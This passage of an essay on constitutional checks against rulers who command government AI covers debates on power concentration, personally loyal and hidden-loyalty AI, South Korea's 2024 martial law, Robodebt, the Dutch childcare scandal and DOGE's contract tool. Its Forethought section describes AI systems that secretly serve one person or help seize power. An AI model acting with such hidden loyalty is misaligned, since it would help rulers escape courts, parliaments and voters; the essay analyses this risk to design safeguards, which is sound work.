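| Democratic input | Mass consultation and elected oversight of AI | Ignore the consultation and pressure the overseers |
| Private users of AI | Technical standards and updated competition law | Enforce them only against opponents |

As the last column suggests, these proposals suit a government that wants to stay in the corridor. Nearly all of them need someone outside the executive with the legal power to require them. Bullock and colleagues say little about who that would be, which is the main gap in an otherwise useful scheme.

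The corridor argument is strongest against limits on how much a government can do, such as a ban on AI in tax collection, and much weaker against limits on who may give an order and what it may contain. For example, if only the legislature can change the income limit for housing benefit, the ministry's software can still process claims just as fast.

A second approval is harder to justify against a military rival, because it takes time and the enemy may have automated its own decisions. One answer is to vary the rule by action, so that an army could shoot down incoming missiles on a single order, or on none, but would need two approvals to attack first. This would not satisfy someone who believes that the side that strikes first wins. But if that belief is correct, a mistaken or malicious first strike is also much more dangerous.

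### Could a secure ruler become a good one?

Some people think the search for limits starts from the wrong idea of what makes rulers bad. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, a debate on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, consider superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) that follows the orders of whoever controls it. Herd argues that giving one person or a small group control of it might be the least bad realistic option.

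Herd believes that the powerful are somewhat worse than average, but that most of them, like most people, wish others more good than harm. In his account, rulers have behaved badly largely because their power was never safe. A king who expected a rival to torture his family had reason to be cruel. He also needed his subjects' labour and wealth, and his advisers had strong reasons to flatter him.

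A ruler with obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would have none of these problems. He could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, and he could ask for the truth whenever he wanted it. Herd expects an ordinary, mildly decent person to become a better one over decades or centuries of safety and honest criticism.

Bad information explains some of the disasters of past dictatorships. In 1959 a Soviet party chief promised to triple meat production in the Ryazan region, and slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that output collapsed afterwards. An honest adviser with good forecasts might have prevented the collapse.

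Herd compares this ruler with a world in which very many people control AI that can invent weapons. He argues that unless defence beats attack for every kind of weapon, somebody vicious will eventually do enormous damage. Preventing that would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome under a single ruler at 1% to 10%, but stresses that he is very unsure. He would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed good values instead of orders.

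His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, points to Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Because one man did both, cousin_it thinks the gap in power explains the difference, and not his character or personal safety. Greed for rubber could also explain it, and a ruler with unlimited machines would not need rubber. But people he had no use for would depend entirely on his liking them. cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that did not protect them.

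The truthful adviser is a weak point too, because the ruler decides whether to have one. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and would be inclined to tell their AI to flatter them too. Even a ruler who wants the truth may use it to do more harm. One commenter unkindly summed up Herd's case as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Herd says that history offers little guidance because no ruler's power has ever been absolute and secure, but that also means there is little evidence for his own optimism.

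Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to seize power with AI. All of them have already won long contests for authority. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, and agrees that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people are like this, and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the chance of a sadistic ruler is about 9%, near the top of Herd's own range. In the earlier table, when AI added more harm than benefit, limits were worth having if that chance was above 0.7%, and even the bottom of Herd's range is higher than that.

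Popper objected that under a benevolent dictator everyone else would lose their responsibility, and with it their rights and duties. This objection would hold even if Herd were right about human nature. Herd replies that people in democracies have little say and know it, which is roughly true of a single voter. But voters together can dismiss a government, while the subjects of a perfectly secure ruler can only wait for him to improve. Herd accepts that the wait may be unpleasant, but if the ruler never improves, nobody can correct the mistake.

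Herd's comparison also leaves out the arrangement that constitutional safeguards aim for, in which a country keeps dangerous AI out of most people's hands but still requires several independent bodies to agree before the government uses it. Herd himself says that a small group under democratic direction would be much better than one person. His argument against giving everyone such an AI may well be right, but it gives no reason to let a president control one alone.

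### What the objections change

Several of these objections should change how safeguards are designed, but none defeats the case for designing government around bad rulers. Frey's work is a reason to let officials help write the rules they work under, and to enforce those rules properly or drop them. Vermeule's objection means that anyone who proposes a safeguard should estimate the harm its delays and false alarms will do, and check that people could follow it in an emergency. The corridor argument supports controlling who commands the state's AI rather than keeping the state weak. Herd's proposal changes the design the least. Honest advice is worth giving to any ruler, but giving it does not require removing the people who can overrule him.

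The fear that safeguards will leave the state too constrained to act effectively is the most likely of the four to justify rejecting a particular safeguard. If an enemy could destroy a country's defences in ten minutes, it would be a bad rule to make the country's army wait an hour before responding, however untrustworthy the president is.

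## Which checks depend on human officials?

Officials also limit rulers in ways that no constitution lists. They refuse orders, delay them, leak them to newspapers or resign over them, and they never have time to enforce every law. Most of these limits arose by accident, so no law protects them, and a government could remove them simply by giving the officials' work to AI.

### Refusal, delay, leaks and resignations

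Suppose the welfare minister wants to stop housing benefit in districts that voted for the opposition, and needs 20 programmers, caseworkers and payment clerks to do it. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling someone, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If software does most of the work and only two people have to know, the chance falls to 19%. Real officials influence one another, and a careful minister picks people he trusts, but two such people are much easier to find than 20.

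An AI model may also refuse an unlawful order if its maker trained it to. But copies of the same model will usually respond to an order in the same way, so it's likely that either all of them will refuse the minister or none will. Human officials are less predictable, so giving them an unlawful order is riskier.

Delaying an order takes less courage than refusing it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) notes that civil servants can work slowly, misread an instruction or not know what the president wants. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders in the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Delay also gives other bodies time to act. If staff need a month to change the payment rules and a court can block the change in two weeks, no family loses any money. An AI agent could change the rules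 the same afternoon, and the court could then only order the ministry to repay the money.

Leaks depend on people who know a secret and object to it. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers a secret Defense Department history that he had worked on. It showed that several presidents had misled the public about the Vietnam War. If software had compiled the history, fewer people would have known what it contained.

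Resignations seldom stop an order, but they can alert the public to it. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy did the same, and the third in line fired the prosecutor. The public saw that two senior lawyers thought the order was wrong, and after the outcry Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. An AI system has no career to give up, so the public gets no such warning when it carries out an order.

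### Enforcing every law

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Three are wider emergency powers, government propaganda, and national security decisions hidden by both official secrecy and opaque AI. The other two, complete enforcement of the law and central control of the bureaucracy, would directly replace officials' judgement.

Rozenshtein begins his argument about enforcement with limited resources. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and a vast number of regulations, so police, prosecutors and agencies have to choose which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation, partly because agencies have to divide limited resources. Rozenshtein thinks discretion over enforcement prevents tyranny by leaving room for mercy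 and context.

If AI could detect every violation and start a case against every violator, leniency would no longer be necessary. The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president could argue that this clause permits or even requires total enforcement, because Congress wrote the laws and the means to enforce them now exist. Rozenshtein adds that the usual constitutional objections might fail, because software that treats identical violations identically could satisfy equal protection and, if it made fewer mistakes than officials, might also satisfy due process.

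If software caught every offender, total punishment would rise without any change in the law. Suppose Congress sets a $5,000 fine for a minor paperwork offence, and officials catch 2% of offenders. The average penalty per offence is $100. With software that catches everyone, the average rises to $5,000, and Congress would have to cut the fine by 98% to restore the old average. People would probably commit fewer offences if they knew they would be caught, but those who slipped up would pay fifty times the old average. Rozenshtein argues that legislatures chose harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most small cases.

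This argument is weakest where it moves from detection to enforcement. Rozenshtein imagines a system at the Department of Homeland Security that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues instructions that immigration officers follow blindly. But AI increases the capacity to detect overstays far more than the capacity to make arrests, detain people and hold hearings. If the system flags 500,000 people and officers can arrest 50,000 a year, somebody has to decide whom to arrest first. Thousands of officers used to share that choice, but under this system whoever controls the software would make it.

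That could suit a bad ruler better than total enforcement, which would also catch his friends. He could put his critics at the top of the list, and each of them would have broken the law. Existing law offers them limited protection. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), another case Rozenshtein cites, the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of a man who had written to the government to say that he would not register for the draft. The government prosecuted almost none of the hundreds of thousands of others who had failed to register. The Court required proof that officials had selected him because of his protest. Proof that they knew their policy would mostly catch protesters was not enough.

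AI could also strengthen the case for judicial review of decisions not to enforce the law. If courts decline to review these decisions partly because enforcement resources are scarce, that reason weakens when resources are plentiful. A judge could ask why the software pursued one offender and ignored another with the same record. But *Heckler* gave other reasons for declining, so courts might not review these decisions unless Congress tells them to.

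### One president's preferences in every agency

The unitary executive theory holds that the US president must control everyone who exercises executive power. Its supporters rely on the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in "a President". Most of the legal dispute has been about firing, because officials whom the president can fire at will have a strong reason to obey.

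The Supreme Court has changed its mind several times about the president's power to fire officials. It backed that power in *Myers* in 1926, then allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from being fired in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Justice Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter when the Court upheld an independent prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988, but according to Rozenshtein, his view had become the majority's by *Seila Law* in 2020.

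Rozenshtein thinks these cases mattered less than they seemed to because, however the courts ruled, no president could supervise nearly three million employees. He estimates that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues and must leave the rest to officials.

AI could remove this limit in stages, first by monitoring staff. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. The team later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same methods could search every work message for signs of dissent.

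Next, developers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could run every memo and recommendation through it. The model would also supply opinions on matters the president had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. The president would occasionally check a few of its decisions to keep it accurate.

Such checks would miss many mistakes. If the model misjudged the president's wishes in 1% of decisions and the president checked 50 at random, there would be about a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. Speeches and posts also contradict one another, so staff would have to decide which ones count, and they could end up with much of the control that the theory gives to the president.

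Sorting replies to an email falls far short of this arrangement, and Rozenshtein gives no example of a government that has built all of it. He says it needs only today's AI tools or those of the next few years. Current chatbots can imitate a politician's stated views fairly easily. Applying those views correctly to a wetlands permit is harder, but a ruler who cares more about obedience than accuracy might not wait until AI can do that.

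Supporters of the theory can answer that central control is democratic, since the whole nation elects the president and permit officers are unelected. The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning. Rozenshtein does not think the argument is good, but he says its logical result would be a model of the president's preferences. The argument is more persuasive where the law leaves a choice open. But voters elect Congress too, and if Congress has said when an agency must grant a permit, the agency has no right to refuse because the president prefers it.

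In *The President's Two Bodies*, the legal scholar Daphna Renan (2020) describes the presidency as both the person who temporarily holds the office and a continuing institution made up of many people. Career officials often have to serve both, and when the two conflict, some side with the institution. An AI system trained on one politician's posts would instead serve the person, while one trained on statutes, court rulings and settled legal advice would come closer to serving the institution.

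### Personally loyal AI

A personally loyal AI obeys one leader or a small group ahead of the law or the office. Forethought's April 2025 paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force for them and civil servants to run the government. These people can withhold their help or demand something in return.

The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter most for taking power. Forethought identifies three risks from such systems:

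- Leaders of an institution could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, and would no longer need the support of human staff.
- A system could have a hidden loyalty, so that it seems to serve an institution while really serving someone else.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, leaving everyone else too weak to resist them.

These forecasts concern technology more capable than the systems in the federal inventory, so evidence about those systems cannot confirm or refute them. The first risk is partly a matter of degree, though. While a bad ruler is in office, an ordinary system that obeys whoever holds the office may have the same effect as one that is personally loyal to the ruler. But if the ruler loses an election or a court case, the ordinary system obeys the successor or the judge, while the personally loyal one keeps obeying the ruler.

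Forethought also worries that a hidden loyalty in one widely used AI model could affect every office that relies on it. Officials can have secret loyalties too, but each has to be recruited separately, and any of them may change their mind.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and tried to use the army against the National Assembly, the country's parliament. He still needed human officials to carry out his orders. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him end martial law.

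South Korea's Constitutional Court later described the events in its verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon told the army's special warfare commander and others to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". He phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some members had to climb a wall to get in, and others never got in. The defence minister had the military counterintelligence commander trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders.

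The soldiers did not clear the chamber. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, well over the 151 votes they needed. Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began.

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The court did not say how much of this passivity was open refusal, deliberate slowness or confusion, but it gave members of parliament time to vote. The delay would have achieved little if parliament had lacked the power to end martial law, and the vote might never have taken place if every soldier had done as Yoon asked.

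The other formal checks took longer. Yoon's party boycotted the first impeachment vote, which failed, but 204 of the 300 members voted to impeach him on 14 December, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. The South Korean judge Eungi Hong recounts in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and removed him on 4 April 2025 without dissent. Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, sees the outcome as a victory for separation of powers. That is right about the four months after the first night, but on that night parliament also depended on soldiers and police who did less than Yoon wanted.

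Many other officials went along with Yoon. He called 11 cabinet members to his office before declaring martial law, and several later testified that he had simply informed them of his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In January 2025, presidential security staff used barricades to keep investigators from arresting him. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating the cabinet's right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and obstructing his arrest.

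The main case against Yoon is still open. A district court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. The Constitutional Court had already rejected that defence because, after declaring martial law, he also sent troops to obstruct parliament.

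Friction from officials does not always stop a leader, as a separate case against Yoon shows. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for approving secret drone flights over North Korea, which it found he had used to create a pretext for martial law. OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* reports the court's findings. The flights continued even though the joint chiefs of staff had advised caution and people involved came to doubt their purpose. The defence minister also told a senior officer to report at once that military action was necessary if North Korea sent more rubbish-carrying balloons, and to do so without telling the chairman of the joint chiefs. Most of the hearings were closed and the court had not published its judgment, so outsiders cannot yet examine the evidence.

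The court also found that Yoon and his associates wanted the pretext partly so that the army would follow them. They took a serious risk of war because they expected soldiers to need a reason to obey. A leader whose forces obeyed without a reason would have less cause to invent a crisis, but would also face one fewer obstacle than Yoon did.

The trials may make officials more careful next time. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that former prime minister Han Duck-soo received 15 years in prison and the former defence minister 30. An appeals court also upheld the former justice minister's conviction for taking part, although it cleared him of other charges. It reasoned that someone with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. Such punishment gives everyone in a chain of command a selfish reason to hesitate,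 as Hume would have wanted. AI systems have no such reason, so using them leaves fewer people whom the threat of prison can influence.

### When officials are the problem

Officials can also obstruct lawful policy. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, state officials and school boards across the South closed schools, rewrote admission rules and fought desegregation lawsuits. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The officials who delayed desegregation had the same tools as a civil servant who delays an unlawful order, and many also believed they were defending the constitution.

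People do not reliably refuse terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion at Józefów, in occupied Poland, told his men to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and elderly people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to do it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed around 1,500 people.

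This is a serious problem for any defence of friction that assumes officials have better morals than rulers. A better defence is that a ruler needs many people, and a few refusals may be enough to slow or expose him. The few refusals at Józefów did neither, because the other men took over the shooting and the victims had no court or parliament to turn to.

Human officials also leave poor records. Much of the Korean evidence had to come from witnesses, because orders went out by phone. Yoon was convicted partly over the destroyed proclamation, and he also faced charges of directing a commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. An AI system could log every instruction, when it was given, and by whom. With such a log, a judge in the housing benefit case might be able to establish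 in an hour that the minister had targeted opposition districts, instead of having to compare the memories of 20 frightened employees.

So AI could weaken informal checks while giving courts and auditors better evidence. That evidence depends on somebody keeping the logs where the minister cannot delete them. According to the US National Archives' advice, using AI does not by itself create an official record. DiNapoli (2026), in a reply to Rozenshtein, treats the effect of a president-centred model on government records as a separate question.

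Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster and less biased, and does not want to keep it out of government. He defends bureaucratic slack and expert dissent because they may be what prevents tyranny. The example of the school officials of the 1950s shows that this argument cannot justify all slack or all dissent.

### When does friction protect liberty?

Whether delay helps depends on what an order does to people and on who can use the extra time.

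| Order | Who could use the delay | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Remove members from South Korea's parliament | Parliament, which could end martial law | Protected liberty |
| Fly drones over North Korea in secret | Hardly anyone outside the chain of command | Little protection, since the flights went ahead |
| Admit Black children to white schools | Officials who wanted to avoid a court ruling | Prolonged a violation of rights |
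| Stop Rosa Lind's housing benefit | Ms Lind, a caseworker or a judge | Could prevent a wrongful loss |
| Make her first payment | Nobody, once the ministry has confirmed her claim | Leaves her without rent money |

Friction from human officials is most useful when the state is about to take away someone's money, freedom or vote, and another body can still stop it. It mostly wastes time when the state owes someone a service and nobody disputes the facts. Secret orders are the hardest case, because officials may have doubts but no safe way to report them to anyone with the power to act.

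A legislature that automates the welfare ministry therefore has a further reason to require an official's signature only for stopping or reducing payments. The official would need enough time to read each case, and legal protection against being dismissed for refusing to sign. Without that protection, the minister could replace her immediately, and her refusal would delay the cut only until he found someone willing to sign.

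## What happened when governments automated decisions without working checks?

Governments have already made mistakes like the one that ended Rosa Lind's housing benefit. Australia wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had claimed benefits, and the Netherlands did the same to many thousands. Both countries had independent courts, an ombudsman and a free press throughout. The US Department of Government Efficiency did less documented harm in 2025, but it used a modern language model.

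### Australia's Robodebt

Australian student and unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid these benefits, compared the income people had reported with the yearly totals their employers had sent to the tax office. When the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the yearly total, the department spread that total evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

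Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and claims a benefit. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the department averages this over 26 fortnights to get A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight. It bills her for A$2,600 and adds a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

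The same thing happened to Deanna Amato, who worked in a café before she became a full-time student in 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out the calculation. The department divided her yearly earnings of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,924.28. It sent its letters to an address she had left years earlier, then took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, the department got her records from her employer and her bank. It had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

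A human official checked Amato's file, phoned her twice and left messages before approving the debt. But the department's manual did not let the official rely on the income Amato had reported at the time unless it was verified in conversation with her. When Amato complained in 2019, another official corrected a mistake in the dates and cut the debt to A$2,504.42, but kept the income averaging. So an official who must sign each decision needs the authority to reject the rule she has been given, as well as time and protection from dismissal.

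Amato's uneven income was typical. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the later inquiry. His article for Austaxpolicy reports that, depending on the benefit, from under 3% to about 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The department's own analysis in 2014, before the scheme began, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

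### Seven warnings

Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. In late 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. The official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), gives these figures and describes a long series of warnings. Many involved a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy.

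| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services removed the word from the proposal but kept averaging in the plan |
| December 2016 | The national body for welfare charities told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts | Ministers attacked critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed |
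| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Social Services gave him a new opinion supporting averaging and an untrue explanation of why the old advice no longer applied |
| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts that relied on averaging alone | Human Services corrected those debts, did not appeal, and continued averaging |
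| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice was that the law did not allow it | Social Services left the advice as a draft and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for the debt of a woman who had gone to court | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government gave up its defence in Amato's case |

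The lawyers and tribunal members kept reaching the right answer, but they could not make the department apply it to everyone. The tribunal ruled on one debt at a time and did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants rarely knew that somebody in their position had won. If the woman whose debt government lawyers examined in March 2019 had won in court, the ruling could have settled the question for everyone. Cancelling her debt was a way to avoid such a ruling. A government that gives up every case it expects to lose can keep using an unlawful rule against people who do not sue.

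The Ombudsman's investigation made things worse. He depended on the departments for legal advice, let Human Services staff contribute heavily to his report, and concluded in April 2017 that the system's debts were accurate on the information available. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Vermeule warns that a precaution can increase the danger it was meant to prevent, and here a weak inspection gave the government a defence it would not otherwise have had.

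Judicial review ended the averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in raising Amato's debt, adding the penalty and taking her refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The government had promised that the original package would save A$1.7 billion, but it later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The government settled a class action in November 2020, and in September 2025, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

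The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing the rules that automated systems apply and giving a body the power to audit those systems. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, warned that whether the public service became strong enough to prevent another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day, which a constitution designed for bad rulers cannot rely on.

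Robodebt seems to have begun as a failure of judgement. The two officials who developed the idea were not lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew at first that this kind of averaging was unlawful. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 contained a false statement that income assessment would not change. The commission found that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had allowed this by not asking why the proposal no longer needed new legislation. Morrison rejected that finding.

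The people running the scheme wanted savings, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to bill people who owed nothing. But the longer the scheme ran, the more they had to lose by admitting the mistake, and by 2017 it had become almost as hard to expose as deliberate misconduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the state covers part of the cost with an allowance. It pays the allowance in advance, based on an estimate, and checks the details later. The tax administration interpreted a 2005 law to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. A mother who received €12,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €400 of her own share would owe the full €12,000, or 30 times the missing amount. Some families had to repay about €30,000 a year for several years.

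The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) how the Dutch tax administration chose whom to check. The administration used a risk model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used citizenship as one of its indicators and selected applicants of foreign origin for detailed scrutiny. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship discriminatory.

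Officials could be just as indiscriminate without the model. In 2013, news broke that a criminal gang had been defrauding the state of housing and healthcare benefits for years, and politicians demanded action. The finance ministry set up an anti-fraud team, which assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad". The team's best-known investigation was of a childminding agency. The authorities unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, but in the end found no fraud.

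Between 2012 and 2019, the tax administration labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. The label was unjustified in 94% of these cases, which would be roughly 23,500 to 33,000 people. "Unjustified" here means that officials had no clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, had not properly recorded their reasons, or had not told the parents what those reasons were. Some of these people may still have made mistakes on their forms.

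Many parents went to court, and some won at first. The tax administration appealed to the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for such cases. The judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule. Another division of the council, which advises on bills, had warned against passing the law without an exception for hardship. The judges did not change their interpretation until 23 October 2019, when they required repayments to be proportionate.

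Other checks also failed. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, but the government waited for the families to apply. That year, the tax administration's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Parliament first saw the memo in October 2020, with the most important passages removed, and did not get the full text until December.

A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December. It blamed parliament and the courts, as well as the tax administration, for breaching basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the next election and he returned to office. Other institutions were also becoming stricter. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, and the Netherlands Court of Audit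 later inspected several government algorithms.

Commentators disagree about whether the system of checks eventually worked. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) calls the failings "serious and systemic" but concludes that the mechanisms for protecting the rule of law did work in the end. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) criticises the opinion as evasive. The commission is right that a court, an inquiry and the press corrected the rule without a revolution. But checks that took this long should not count as a success, because families were harmed for years and the state cannot give them back that time.

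Poor judgement was mostly to blame, although the officials who held back the memo were protecting themselves or their ministers. In the Netherlands, parliament, ministers and tax officials all wanted to be strict about fraud, and the highest judges thought the law required strictness, so the branches did not resist one another as Madison had counted on them to do. Separation of powers gives little protection against a mistake that all the branches share, particularly when its victims are few and unpopular.

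### The Department of Government Efficiency

The US Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, used AI to review contracts as well as employees' emails. In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a tool for finding contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, had written it for DOGE. His program gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The instructions favoured keeping contracts for direct patient care but did not define important terms.

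The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. Those estimates total over $37 billion, which should have made anyone who added them up suspicious.

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The department said that its staff reviewed every contract first, and Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to run his code and do what it said. The staff may have read each contract carefully and caught some of the tool's bad advice, or they may have hurried and followed its list in many cases. Haste is plausible because President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts.

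The checks on the tool were weak. The president had fired the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, in January 2025. Democrats in Congress asked which contracts the department had cancelled but could not get a full answer. The public learned how the tool worked because journalists obtained the code. No court or auditor is known to have stopped it. Lavingia lost his job that spring after talking to a reporter. By November, the head of the government's personnel office had told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

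Less is known about the emails. Of the two uses Rozenshtein describes, the sorting of replies to the resignation offer is better documented. Wired reported in May 2025 that it had seen material showing DOGE staff using Meta's model for this. For the weekly lists, NBC News cited three unnamed sources who described a plan to have AI assess whether jobs were necessary. No public evidence shows that an employee lost a job because of how a model assessed a reply. Several agency heads, including some Trump appointees, told their staff not to answer the first request for a list, and the government ended the weekly lists in August.

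Cutting waste is a legitimate aim, and the contract tool looks like poor judgement by people in a hurry. The motives behind the emails are harder to assess. A government looking for unnecessary jobs and one looking for disloyal employees could both start by asking everyone what they did last week, and could use the same software. An outsider would need to see the instructions to know which aim the government had.

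### How much do the older cases tell us about AI?

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal involved much simpler technology than the AI of 2026. Robodebt's central calculation could be done on paper. The Dutch risk model learned from data, so the Venice Commission calls it AI, but it only selected people for checking, and the demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law. These cases therefore cannot show how accurate modern AI would be in a benefits office, or whether it would carry out an unlawful order. They are better evidence of what happens to courts, ombudsmen and legal advisers when a government applies one bad rule to many people.

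Modern AI might have prevented some of the harm. A system that could read Amato's file and request payslips from her employer would probably have found that her earnings fell when she began to study. It might also have flagged that the law required fortnightly figures. But the government's own lawyers had already pointed this out, and the department had left one piece of legal advice in draft. It could have ignored a software warning too.

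AI might also have helped Robodebt to last longer. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, which made them hard to challenge but also made people suspicious. A language model could have written each person a fluent, polite and wrong explanation. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, which used up some of the promised savings. Chatbots could have handled many of those enquiries cheaply, giving the government less reason to ask why so many people were complaining.

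### Are human officials any better?

Human officials can decide similar cases very differently. When the US Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before one of its judges. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office studied decisions from these hearings between 2007 and 2015. After adjusting for differences between the claims and claimants, it estimated that a typical claim's chance of approval could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it.

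People can also be corrupt. David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, approved more than 3,000 claims from the clients of one lawyer, who paid him over $600,000 in bribes. Two employees in his office complained about him for years before the authorities acted. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and went to prison. If software had decided the claims, the lawyer could not have bribed it, but he might have bribed whoever controlled its settings.

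These examples are a strong argument against protecting human discretion for its own sake, since software could at least give the same answer to the same claim. But software can be consistent and still inaccurate, as Robodebt's averaging formula was. A claimant may get a different answer from a second human judge on appeal, whereas the Dutch parents found that the highest court would apply the same harsh rule to all of them.

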